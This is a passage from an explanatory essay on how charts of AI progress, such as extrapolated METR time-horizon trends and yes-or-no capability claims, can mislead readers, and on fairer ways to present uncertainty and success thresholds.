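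In a more sophisticated version, Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but argues that new technologies keep replacing old ones, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Data on one technology can't establish that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more cautious argument, which Fisher and Severini summarise as depending on current trends continuing and superintelligence being possible. A line that runs off the top of a chart doesn't show that either condition holds.

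They also argue that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first. If companies and governments speed up because they think a rival will build the technology anyway, the prediction helps to make itself true. This is probably the strongest reason to be careful with extrapolated lines. But they studied arguments and didn't test whether charts make readers feel that AI is inevitable. Adams's failed prediction also doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong.

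A chart can show urgency without implying that the outcome is fixed. In 2020, governments showed steep curves of COVID-19 cases because they wanted people to help flatten them. Someone charting AI progress could end the solid line at the last measured model and draw several labelled continuations. If the horizon is 40 hours now, in a year it would be about 400 hours at the recent pace, 130 at the older one, and still 40 if progress stopped. The range gets much wider further ahead. Kwa notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing one assumption about how growth speeds up can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

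Presenting the trend as urgent may also have less effect than supporters of that approach hope. In the COVID-19 experiments, linear charts made growth seem faster but had little or no effect on people's policy views. Communicators who choose a scale because it looks dramatic therefore risk losing readers' trust for little gain, although attitudes to AI may be easier to change than attitudes to lockdowns were.

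### When yes-or-no displays are fair

Yes-or-no results raise the same dispute because they make a strong impression, as they did in the freezing-lake experiments. Mollick presents a result this way when he announces that "The Otter Test has fallen".

The best argument for yes-or-no displays is that many real outcomes are yes or no. For example, a model either runs on a phone or doesn't. Someone deciding whether to let software work unsupervised needs to know if it is reliable enough, and a slowly rising average can hide the moment when it becomes reliable enough.

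The best argument against yes-or-no claims about what AI can do is that the communicator usually decides what counts as a yes. An invented model with a one-hour horizon, for example, has a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task, so it "can" do the task if the required success rate is 50% but not if it is 80%. At the recent pace of progress, a writer could shift the date of a breakthrough by about eight months by switching between those two thresholds, without changing any data.

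A yes-or-no display is therefore most informative when its threshold comes from the task itself or from a decision people face, and when the chart maker chose that threshold before seeing the results. Showing the success rate next to the display should also help people see whether the change was gradual, though the lake experiments didn't test that combination.
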